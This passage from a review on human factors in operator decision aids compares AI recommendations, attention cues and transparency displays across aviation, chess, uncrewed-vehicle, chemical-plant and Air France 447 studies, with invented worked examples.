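Berlin was not among the recommended airports because its weather was slightly worse. Its runway was also a little wet, which the aid marked in red. Pilots without AI either said the wet runway was not critical or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the red mark agreed that the runway was fine but still found the mark hard to ignore. One pilot with hints said they had looked at Hanover because red "doesn't look so good". The mark was accurate, but the designers had set its threshold too low for experienced pilots. Pilots with recommendations also saw the red mark, so they had two reasons to pass over Berlin.

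Zhang and colleagues had expected hints to slow pilots down, but they did not. After the engine failure, pilots decided 85 seconds faster with recommendations than with no AI, 99 seconds faster with hints and 119 seconds faster with both. These estimates are also rough, and the interval for recommendations runs from 4 seconds slower to 174 seconds faster. When Hamburg closed, there was no hurry, and all four groups took about the same time to decide.

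The heart attack happened over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and all but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, the closest airport, which the aid also recommended. Pilots with only recommendations tended to start with Casablanca and check it, which took about as long as deciding without AI. In the group with both hints and recommendations, several pilots had already used the hints to plan for an urgent landing, and six of the eight treated the recommendation as confirmation. That group decided 82 seconds faster than the group with only recommendations, although such a difference would arise by chance 7% of the time.

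Planning ahead helped less in the other two scenarios. Pilots spent several minutes securing the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved. Before Hamburg closed, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

The Hanover result comes from one decision by each pilot, after two scenarios in which the aid's advice had been reasonable. Airlines normally have two pilots in the cockpit, and the second pilot might have mentioned the traffic. The experiment also did not separately test situation awareness or workload, so a pilot who overlooked the traffic may still have known everything else about the flight.

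In the interviews, 17 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All 32 accepted the coloured hints, which one pilot called "less patronizing". Pilots may therefore be less wary of cues than of recommendations, even though a cue had just drawn some of them towards Hanover.

### The moves after the best move

Operators usually make decisions in sequence. For example, an air traffic controller who turns an aircraft has to bring it back onto its route a few minutes later. Chess is convenient for studying such sequences because programs can calculate extremely good moves and score the moves people make after they stop receiving help.

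*Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) reports an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. They played some full games without help. In others, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In the rest, it flagged such moments as important but didn't suggest a move.

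In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers report that players chose better moves when the AI showed them the best one, but then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. When the AI only flagged the moment, the immediate improvement was smaller, but the players' later moves improved as well. All the advice was highly accurate, so the later decline among players who were shown the best move is separate from the harm of following a wrong recommendation.

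The researchers attribute this to the advice interrupting players' thinking and reducing their effort. One player admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The best move may also have led players into positions they didn't know how to play. Suppose the best move gives up a knight for an attack that works only if the next four moves are exact. A player who found the sacrifice has probably worked out those moves, but one who copied it has not. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) notes that recommending the optimal move assumes optimal play afterwards, which people may not manage. It also reports that positions with a weak enemy king were strongly associated with interventions for low-skilled players but not for high-skilled ones, perhaps because strong players already know how to finish such an attack.

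Experimenters can control who gets the advice, but the advice changes the positions that players face. To find out whether those positions explain the advised players' mistakes, experimenters could give the same positions to people who had seen no advice. If these people made just as many mistakes, the positions would be the problem. If they made fewer, the advised players had probably stopped thinking.

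Either explanation could apply to a controller, who may accept a recommended turn without much thought or find the aircraft on a route they hadn't planned for. But aircraft keep flying while the controller thinks, unlike a chess position, which changes only when a player moves.

INSEAD Knowledge gives no figure for the later decline, but both kinds of help led to better results than no help, so the decline did not cancel the benefit of seeing the best moves. Even experts benefited somewhat more from seeing the best move than from a flag that a good move was available. They got over 70% of that benefit from the flags alone, and less experienced players got less from them.

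A flag also gives players more information in chess than it might give operators elsewhere. It marks a position as worth extra time, which an AI can judge only because it has already compared the possible moves. A control-room aid that only detects an unusual pressure helps much less.

These games could not show whether advice weakens skill over months. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week field experiment that examined this question with more than 200 chess-club students. All the students received automatic alerts, and the experiment examined the effect of also letting students ask for the solution.

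### Information with and without an answer

If people think harder without a recommendation, that is also when extra information should help them most. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this prediction by varying the information and the recommendation separately. They asked 142 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions.

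The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The weights of these factors varied by mission, for example 45% for time, 45% for discoverability and 10% for fuel. Traffic or other conditions along a vehicle's path could change its figures, so students had to find the relevant conditions on a map and adjust for them.

One group saw only this basic information. Another also saw bars showing the score the aid had calculated for each vehicle, and a third saw the bars together with the conditions and figures behind them. Every student completed 60 missions with a recommended vehicle and 60 without. The recommendation was right in 82.5% of missions. The recommendations and the bars came from the same calculations, so errors affected both. For instance, if the aid missed traffic on one vehicle's path, that vehicle's bar was too short, and the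 aid might recommend that vehicle.

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all students | 85% | 89% |
| Correct choices, students with extra information | 86% | 91% |
| Time for a correct choice, all students | 17.4 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), students with extra information | 57 | 55 |
| Correct judgements of whether the extra information was accurate | 94% | 93% |

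Recommendations made students more accurate and slightly faster. With recommendations, students who had the extra information chose better than those who did not, by about half a standard deviation. Without recommendations, the extra information did not significantly affect accuracy, but it slowed students down and increased their workload.

This result is the opposite of what Gegoff and colleagues predicted, and it is evidence against a large advantage for withholding the recommendation. It doesn't prove that information helps only alongside a recommendation, because the benefit was not significantly larger with recommendations than without them (p = .28).

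Students examined the information a little more carefully when they had no recommendation, but they were only about one percentage point better at judging whether it was accurate. In this task, the extra scrutiny did not make up for losing a recommendation that was usually right.

The students also did not accept every recommendation. Always following the recommendations would have given 82.5% correct answers, a lower score than students achieved without recommendations. Students who had both recommendations and extra information scored 91%, so they must have rejected about half of the wrong recommendations even if they accepted every correct one.

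The bars do part of the analysis and leave students to combine the results, so they are not cues in the narrow sense. In the controller's case, they are closer to a display of predicted separation than to a highlight. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about simple alerts. The students also learned after every mission whether their choice and the recommendation had been correct, and operators seldom get such prompt feedback.

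### Suggestions in a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied an AI aid that proposes specific actions. In a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, 47 participants dealt with faults, some with the aid and some without it. The aid identified the problem, gave a procedure that it updated as the situation changed, and suggested values for the controls.

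The aid chose its advice with two methods. One was deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and receiving higher scores when they bring the process closer to its target. The other was a dynamic influence diagram, a network of possible causes, actions and outcomes that experts build from their knowledge of the plant. For each action $a_i$, such a diagram can calculate the expected value

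$$EU(a_i) = \sum_{j} U(a_i, h_j)\,P(h_j \mid \epsilon)$$

Here, $h_j$ is a possible explanation of the readings, $P(h_j \mid \epsilon)$ is its probability given the evidence, and $U(a_i, h_j)$ is how good action $a_i$ would be if that explanation were true. The software picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the pressure reading in a tank drops because of either a stuck valve or a faulty sensor. The values below are invented.

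| Action | Value if the valve is stuck | Value if the sensor is faulty | Expected value, 70% chance of a stuck valve | Expected value, 20% chance of a stuck valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the backup valve | 90 | 40 | 75 | 50 |
| Check the sensor | 20 | 100 | 44 | 84 |

If the software estimates a 70% chance that a valve is stuck, it recommends opening the backup valve. An operator who knows that a technician was working on the sensor that morning might estimate 20%, which would make checking the sensor the better choice. If the screen showed only "open the backup valve", the operator would have no reason to mention the technician. A cue that the pressure reading was abnormal might prompt the operator to do so, because they would have to ask why it was abnormal.

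Abbas and colleagues report in their introduction that the aid significantly improved performance and reduced workload. They are inconsistent about situation awareness, listing an increase among the results in their abstract but warning in the introduction of a potential for reduced awareness and overreliance. The abstract of *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), an earlier version of the article, also lists increased awareness. Both versions describe the same experiment with the same 47 participants, so the earlier one doesn't resolve the inconsistency.

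The experiment measured awareness with SART and SPAM, which can easily disagree, and neither tests what participants would know without the screens. The experiment is better evidence for lower workload than for a gain or loss in awareness, at least until other researchers repeat it and ask participants what they know once the aid is gone.

It also compares AI support with no AI support, so it can't show whether cues would have done better than recommendations. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues that has the same limitation. In it, 32 graduate students used an aid for identifying the right procedure in a nuclear plant, and the aid cut both their errors and their decision times by 25%.

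### Choosing between them

Recommendations suit situations that leave no time to think. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a system that tells pilots how to change course to avoid a mid-air collision. But a recommendation saves little time if the operator stops to check it, as pilots did with Casablanca. When time is short, a recommendation helps most if the operator has already thought the situation through, or if the aid is reliable enough that the organisation wants people to follow it immediately. In the second case, the organisation accepts that nobody will catch the aid's occasional mistakes in time.

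Cues require an operator who can find the solution. A trainee controller who sees two highlighted aircraft may not know which turns would work, and the chess results suggest that less experienced people need more explicit help. Operators' expertise is a weaker safety argument for withholding recommendations from them, because it does not reliably protect them. The pilots who chose Hanover were professionals, as are, usually, the controllers, pilots and plant operators who use such aids.

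An aid's average reliability is less informative than whether its users can see its mistakes. Gegoff's students rejected about half or more of the wrong recommendations when they had the extra information, while only two of the eight pilots with recommendations alone thought of the traffic in Hanover. The students could find every relevant fact on the screen, and they saw the aid make a mistake in roughly one of every six missions. The pilots had to remember something the aid never displayed, after it had given them good advice twice. Both experiments are small or artificial, but this difference probably explains more of the results than either group's general attitude to AI. When an aid leaves out facts that only the operator knows, designers have a good reason to prefer cues.

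Those cues still need a suitable threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Lindvall and co-workers that leads pathologists to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without showing the software's prediction of whether they do. The designers set a low threshold so that the system misses as little as possible, which produces more false alarms. A pathologist who finds nothing in the suggested parts can then be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. The pathologist makes every diagnosis but doesn't have to search the whole of a huge image. The same low threshold worked badly for Berlin's wet runway, because pilots took the red mark as a judgement on the airport.

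The number of decisions the operator must make afterwards also matters. Suppose a recommendation improves the immediate decision by $R$ points but makes each of the next $n$ unaided decisions worse by $L$. A cue improves the immediate decision by a smaller amount, $C$, and each later one by $G$. The recommendation gives the better total when

$$R - nL > C + nG, \quad\text{or}\quad n < \frac{R - C}{L + G}$$

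With invented values of 10 for $R$, 7 for $C$, 1 for $L$ and 0.5 for $G$, the recommendation is better only if fewer than two unaided decisions follow. For a novice who gains only 3 points from the cue, the recommendation is better if up to four unaided decisions follow. A collision warning may call for a single manoeuvre, so later decisions matter little. A controller who will work the same sector for another hour, with an aid that handles only some of the conflicts, has many unaided decisions ahead. The chess experiment gives reason to think that $L$ and $G$ are above zero for chess players, but nobody has measured them in a control room.

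## Showing the operator what the aid knows and why

An aid could give operators a recommendation and show how it arrived there. Operators would get a quick answer and could check it against the facts it depends on. Human factors researchers use the term "transparency" for information that shows what the aid is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

The students Gegoff and colleagues tested made better use of recommendations when they could see the aid's calculations. But they had only one decision to make at a time. An operator in a busy control room who studies the aid's reasoning has less time to watch the process.

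### Three levels on one screen

Many designers of transparent aids start from the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, in which the "agent" is the aid. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published it in 2014. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model's three levels as the aid's purpose and intention, the rationale behind its advice, and the outcomes it projects if the operator follows that advice.

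Here is how a screen might present all three to the controller whose two aircraft will pass three miles apart.

| SAT level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Turn the northbound aircraft 20 degrees left. Aim: at least five miles between this pair, with little delay |
| 2. Reasoning | Both aircraft are at 35,000 feet and will pass three miles apart in six minutes. Assumes that neither changes altitude or speed |
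| 3. Expected outcome | The pair will pass almost 15 miles apart. The northbound aircraft will leave the sector about a minute late |

Each level can expose a different mistake. If the northbound aircraft is short of fuel, the first level shows the controller that the aid is not giving this special weight. A controller who has just cleared the eastbound aircraft to descend can see from the second level that the aid lacks this information, so the turn may be unnecessary. The third level gives the controller a prediction to check against what happens. If the separation hasn't grown as predicted a minute after the turn, the pilot may have misheard the instruction.

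The levels mirror Endsley's three levels of situation awareness but describe the aid. They overlap, since the three-mile prediction in the second row is a forecast. Experimenters usually test several levels together. Tatasciore and colleagues compared roughly the first level with all three. An earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared the first two with all three. Neither comparison measures how much each level contributes by itself.

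A display of the aid's reasoning helps least when the aid has left something out. If the aid has no record of a newly closed block of airspace, a line on the screen reading "closed airspace checked" would falsely reassure the controller. Drawing the closed areas the aid used and showing when it last updated them would be better, because the controller could see that the new one is missing. The controller would still have to look for the gap, though, and most of Zhang's pilots who were given only recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover.

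### Knowing the aid and knowing the traffic

A controller could answer every question about the proposed turn without having noticed a third aircraft climbing towards the same level. That controller understands the aid but has poor awareness of the situation. The two overlap, because a controller who reads that the pair will pass three miles apart learns something about the traffic. But during the ten seconds it takes to read about one pair, the controller isn't looking at the other aircraft. If the aid then stops working, its goals and reasoning no longer matter much, and the controller needs to know where all the aircraft are.

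Experimenters could measure operators' awareness of the aid separately from their awareness of the situation by asking about both when they freeze a simulation. For example, they could ask which aircraft the aid recommends turning and which aircraft are climbing. If they ask only about the aid, they could conclude that a display improves situation awareness when it has just made the aid easier to follow.

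The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 studies. In the nine that measured situation awareness, transparency either improved it or had no effect. In one study, people monitored a robotic squad member moving through a city. They understood more and predicted better when the display also showed hazards, constraints in the surroundings and uncertainties. Much of this information was about the city, which is probably why it helped people understand the situation and not only the robot. In another study, nuclear operators reported better awareness when they received spoken and visual information about what the automation was doing, though the study used SART, a measure biased towards less demanding tasks.

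In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. However, interpreting that information was their only task, and on a real bridge they would also have other work to attend to.

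Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency with licensed nuclear crews in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two of three simulator experiments, crews performed better with displays that showed what automatic devices in individual parts of the plant were doing. These devices included controllers and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions are met. The benefit did not reappear in the third experiment, where automated procedures took over plant operations and had their own displays. This may be because a display of what a valve's controller is doing also gives the crew information about the valve, while an accurate display of a procedure system can give them much less information about the plant.

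Transparency may make people look at the situation less. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* that participants checked an aid's advice less often when they could see more of its reasoning, and their decisions did not become more accurate. Checking less would be a reasonable way to reduce workload if the display contained everything they needed, but a display from the same software as the advice will probably repeat its mistakes.

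### Fewer errors and more dependence

The largest meta-analysis of the effects of transparency, by Sargent and colleagues (2023), covers 89 experiments. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarise its findings as a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed, better situation awareness and more dependence on the aid. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, gives several of the effect sizes in standard deviations.

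| Effect of more transparency on | All results | Routine tasks | When the aid fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the aid | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |

If errors follow a bell curve, an average operator with the more transparent aid would make fewer errors in routine work than about 85% of operators with the less transparent one. When the aid fails, that figure drops to about 67%. The benefit during failures is still useful but less than half as large, and failures are the main reason to keep operators informed.

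Dependence also increases four times as much when the aid fails as in routine work, which suggests overreliance. Yet errors fell even when the aid failed. If the only possible error is to follow wrong advice, people can't follow more of it and make fewer errors. The two averages therefore probably reflect different experiments or different kinds of failure. For example, an aid that fails to mention one problem may still be right about the others.

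Other pooled evidence is less favourable. In a 2023 University of Toronto thesis, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies may be too few to detect a benefit if the displays and tasks differ widely, but the result is a reason for caution about expecting a new display to bring an improvement of a whole standard deviation.

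### Operators who choose how much to see

People may benefit little from an explanation because they don't read it properly. Tatasciore and colleagues let students decide how much information to see, because they thought operators who asked for more would have a reason to use it.

As in Gegoff's experiment, the students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, this time for 150 missions with an aid that was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the aid gave to each factor, such as fuel use. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of its calculations. A rain symbol appeared above a bar if the calculation included rain. A student who saw rain on a vehicle's path on the map, but no symbol on the graph, could tell that the aid had made a mistake.

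In the first experiment, 73 students used the basic display for 50 missions, used the fuller one for another 50, and chose between them for the remaining 50. Before each mission, they saw a six-second preview and rated the mission's difficulty. In the second experiment, 88 new students saw no preview, but in the missions where they had a choice, they could ask for the fuller display at any time.

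Students asked for the fuller display on 39% of these missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment never asked for it and four always did. In the second, 21 of the 88 never did. In the first experiment, students asked for it mainly on hard missions, which they had rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. Students asked for it only slightly more often on high-risk missions (40%) than on low-risk ones (37%), even though a mistake on a high-risk mission reduced their bonus more.

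Participants were no more accurate when they could choose the display than when they always had the fuller one. In the first experiment, students accepted correct advice 88% of the time with the basic display, 92% with the fuller one and 91% when they could choose. None of the arrangements made them significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. They rated their workload higher when they could choose, perhaps because choosing is itself a task, but the second experiment did not find this increase.

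Asking for more information on hard missions is sensible, but the aid can also give wrong advice on missions that look easy. Students would have needed to suspect a mistake already to ask at the right moments. They were also still learning the task, and experienced operators might choose differently.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones that used similar tasks. Across all six, the fuller display sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and increased accuracy. But accuracy rose because students accepted more of the correct advice. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid in general.

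A bias towards agreeing can improve average accuracy simply because most of the advice is right. Suppose an aid is right on a fraction $r$ of decisions. If a new display raises the acceptance of correct advice by $g$ and lowers the rejection of wrong advice by $l$, overall accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = r\,g - (1-r)\,l$$

When the aid is right 80% of the time, raising the acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% adds 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, correct decisions in every 100. Students would have to become 16 percentage points worse at rejecting wrong advice to cancel this gain. If the aid were right 99% of the time, the same rise would add almost four correct decisions in 100. Only one recommendation in 100 would be wrong, so accuracy would improve even if people accepted every wrong recommendation. An organisation that judges a display for a highly reliable aid by average accuracy could therefore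 approve one that only persuades operators to agree with the aid.

There is also some evidence that transparency helps less when an aid is already reliable. Short reports that in the earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, more transparency made people less likely to reject correct advice when the aid was right 65% of the time, but not when it was right 90% of the time. Short's two experiments, in which people used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school, showed a similar trend.

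### The facts of the task instead of an explanation

Explaining an aid's answer encourages operators to reason backwards from it. Before the aid answers, designers could instead show operators the facts it uses. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Members of the public played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe along a path that the aid had calculated.

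Some participants began with three screens of task context, showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe enough to land and then saw the aid's judgement, which was always correct at this step. The other participants skipped these screens. Everyone then studied six charts of the planned path, covering factors such as heating and acceleration, and decided whether to land. They then saw the aid's decision and could change their own.

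The journal article *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* reports that task context improved people's awareness and performance, reduced overreliance, and helped them recognise when they should not follow the aid. Ninety participants worked with an aid whose final advice was always right, and another 90 with one that was right 60% of the time and failed under a particular condition that participants did not know about.

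*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) then compared task context with explanations, using data from 180 people. One group had the context screens, one had a one-sentence explanation with the aid's decision, one had both, and one had neither. The explanation named two or three charts that supposedly supported the decision. When the aid was wrong, these charts were ambiguous or contradicted its decision, so a careful reader might notice the error. The aid was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather.

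Participants with neither kind of help made the right final decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for those given context, an explanation or both. The three groups with help did not differ significantly in accuracy. Nor did the four groups differ significantly in how often their final decisions matched the aid's. Both kinds of help increased mental demand, context slightly more than explanations. Even with help, people agreed with the aid roughly 40% of the time when it was wrong.

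Context and explanations seem to have differed more in their effect on people who initially disagreed with the aid. Those who had only an explanation switched to the aid's decision somewhat more often than those who had seen the context, which Srivastava and Feigh interpret as more reliance on the aid. They report a p-value below .0001 for this measure, but their test statistic (F = 3.469 with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom) gives about .02. The test also covers all four groups at once, so it doesn't establish a difference between context and explanations in particular.

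The comparison has other weaknesses. The data for the groups with no help and with context alone came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people among all four groups at the same time. People with context also had to make an extra judgement about the conditions, and they received correct feedback on it. This extra thought about the landing might have made them less willing to switch, whatever the screens showed. The context also included the weather, which was what caused the aid to fail. This kind of display would help much less if it left out the decisive fact, such as the traffic at Hanover.

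Even so, if task context works about as well as an explanation, designers can keep operators informed without explaining a complicated algorithm. The air traffic controller's aid could show the aircraft, storms, closed airspace and pilots' requests first, and the proposed turn a few seconds later. The controller would then have some time to think about the traffic before seeing an answer.

### Finding the time to read

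In her 2023 article *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, Endsley distinguished transparency from explanations mainly by timing. Transparency supports situation awareness during a task, while explanations usually describe afterward how a system reached a result. The National Academies similarly define transparency as "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system". Explanations can improve an operator's mental model, which helps on later shifts. But a controller with six minutes until two aircraft pass too close needs to know now that the aid assumes neither will descend.

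Fallon, Blaha and colleagues (2019), in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, warned that extra information about how an aid works may increase workload. Suppose a controller needs 40 seconds to resolve a conflict alone and 24 seconds when the aid proposes a turn. If reading the aid's reasoning takes 12 seconds, only 4 of the 16 seconds saved are left. A controller who reads it for 41% of conflicts, the average rate at which the students in Tatasciore's study asked for more, would save about 11 seconds per conflict. But selective reading catches the aid's mistakes only if the controller happens to choose the conflicts where the aid is wrong.

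The objection does not always hold, since transparency reduced workload in the six pooled experiments with uncrewed vehicles. The fuller display did some calculations that students would otherwise have done themselves. But without a recommendation, similar information slowed Gegoff's students down and increased their workload. None of these students had a dozen other vehicles to watch, and an added panel can clutter a screen.

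In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about a vehicle. They were less accurate and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds. Making the aid more transparent improved accuracy overall, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

Designers can avoid some of this burden by explaining the aid before work begins. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid that recommended turning left or right. The instructions explained that the aid based its recommendations on safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation at sea. Students followed its advice more often than those in an earlier experiment, and kept a safer distance from other ships. But the researchers had also changed the aid, which had not used the navigation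 rules in the earlier experiment. Students may have followed it more because its advice now matched rules they had just learned.

Telling people about an aid's bias in advance does not always change how much they trust it. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had people watch a simulated algorithm make mistakes and told some of them beforehand about a real bias in its performance. This information had no effect on their trust ratings or on the brain responses the researchers measured. The researchers suggest that people develop trust mainly by watching how a system performs.

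A confidence rating takes almost no time to read, but it may not help operators. In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of the participants how confident the aid was in each recommendation, and this did not help. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, also found no gain in accuracy from confidence information, although showing the aid's reasoning did help. This may be because a controller who sees a rating of 70% knows that the turn might be wrong but has nothing to check. A controller can read "Assumes that neither aircraft changes altitude" in about two seconds and compare it with what they know.

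The best type of explanation may also depend on how uncertain the situation is. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI aid. They did worse when the evidence was ambiguous, and fuller explanations helped particularly in those cases. That experiment measured performance, trust and reliance, but a designer also needs to know how much workload the explanations add and whether they improve awareness. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to compare how types of explanation affect workload, awareness, performance and trust, in a simulator where the situation keeps changing while people read.

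## When an added aid confuses

Anything designers add to an operator's screen, including an explanation, takes time to read. An added aid can also distract the operator at a bad moment or conflict with existing instruments and procedures. An aid that works well in a demonstration can therefore make the whole job harder.

### Two lists of options

In the coloured-box experiment from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber also varied across trials whether the students, the computer or both came up with the options. Performance was significantly worse when both contributed than when either did it alone.

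An aid's suggestions should add good ideas to the operator's own, but they also give the operator more to read and compare. Suppose an air traffic controller needs 15 seconds to think of three possible turns and 10 seconds to choose one. If an aid lists the turns and the controller reads the list in 5 seconds, the decision takes 15 seconds instead of 25. If the controller thinks of three turns and then also reads the aid's three, the decision takes at least 30 seconds, and probably longer because there are six turns to compare. These figures are invented, but they show how an aid can add reading time without removing any of the original work.

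The students were playing a fast game in which delays hurt their performance. An engineer planning next month's maintenance might find a longer list worth the time it takes to read. For urgent work, though, the result is a reason to have either the person or the computer produce the options, but not both.

### More alarms than anyone can read

Extra information can also hide what was already on the screen. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Buncefield oil depot in England, which exploded in 2005. The operators' overlapping windows obscured some critical alarms and took extra effort to move between.

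Alarms compete for attention too. One fault in a plant can set off dozens of alarms within minutes, because a drop in pressure changes a flow, which changes a temperature, and each has its own threshold. Engineers call this an alarm flood. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. reviewed the published evidence and concluded that suppressing the less important alarms had helped less than people expected. Suppressing them seems to deprive operators of information they use.

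Stanton et al. then tested how well people pick out the alarms that matter, which made up 2%, 6% or 10% of all the alarms. An alarm appeared every one, four or eight seconds. This pace affected how well people detected the important alarms, but the percentage did not.

A simple calculation suggests why. If an operator needs two seconds to read an alarm and a new one arrives every second, the operator reads only 30 of the 60 that arrive in the first minute, and the backlog keeps growing. If one arrives every four seconds, the operator can read them all and is free half the time. The share of alarms that matter doesn't change this calculation if the operator has to read every alarm to find out which ones do. But it can affect whether operators keep looking, since they may start to ignore a system whose alarms are mostly false. People in an experiment who have been told to look for certain alarms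 have less reason to stop looking.

Colour-coding alarms by priority removes no information, but it could let operators skip some alarms without reading them. Amazu and her co-authors tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, the same kind of plant in which Abbas and colleagues tested their AI aid. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with three faults of increasing difficulty. Each of four groups had a different combination of support. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the system had helped them tell the alarms' priorities apart and how helpful the written procedures had been. The ratings below are averages over the three faults.

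| Alarms | Procedures | AI advice | Help with priorities | Help from procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All white | Paper | No | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Coloured by priority | Paper | No | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Coloured by priority | Screen | No | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Coloured by priority | Screen | Yes | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The low rating of 2.6 is not very informative, since that group's alarms had no visible priorities to help them. The participants' behavior is better evidence. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), the same researchers report that the group with white alarms reacted more slowly than the others, opened more windows than they needed, and acknowledged more alarms. Some worked through the wrong procedure, failed to fix the problem, and only then found the right procedure.

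Coloured alarms did not stop people from being distracted. During the third fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to. An instruction to ignore alarms is evidently hard to follow while they keep appearing, so training may not be enough to solve an alarm flood.

### Advice on top of procedures

In the group with AI advice, the screen showed both the usual procedure for each alarm and a box with the AI's suggestion. The two largely duplicated each other. Some participants tried to follow both at once, became confused, and thought the procedure and the suggestion conflicted. They then tended to stop using the AI.

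Some duplication is useful because an operator can check one source against the other, but only if it is easy to tell whether they agree. For example, a procedure might say to switch a valve to manual, check the flow and then open the valve to 70%, while the AI suggests opening it to 70% straight away. Both may lead to the same result, but an operator in the middle of the procedure has to work out whether the AI has skipped a step or determined that it is unnecessary. Marking the AI's suggestion at the relevant step of the procedure would remove much of this work.

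*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* reports that AI support in a simulated control room improved performance and reduced workload, but may have reduced situation awareness. An aid that helps on average can still confuse some of its users. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestions immediately, others skipped crucial steps while following them, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. The researchers gave no counts for these observations, so it is unclear how common the problems were.

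### The flight director on Air France 447

The duplicated advice in the formaldehyde plant only seemed to conflict. On Air France flight 447, one aid may have been guiding the pilot towards a stall while another was warning of it. The Airbus A330, like the aircraft in the next example, used conventional automation that follows fixed rules, not AI, but any system that bases its advice on bad data can cause the same problem.

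The aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. France's civil aviation safety investigation authority, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the two copilots had to fly by hand while the captain was out of the cockpit. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings failed, killing all 228 people on board.

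Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the flight director may have encouraged the crew to raise it. The flight director uses a pair of green bars in the centre of the main flight display to show pilots how to move the controls to reach a desired flight path. When the speed readings failed, the bars disappeared, but they came back several times without any action by the crew, whereas the autopilot stayed off until someone pressed a button. Under the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots were supposed to switch the flight director off, but the crew never connected the failed speed readings with that procedure.

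Investigators can establish what the equipment did with more confidence than how it affected the crew.

| Aid | What the equipment did | What the BEA inferred about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flight director | Its bars disappeared and reappeared several times | Their return made them seem valid, and they could have influenced the pilot's response to the stall warning |
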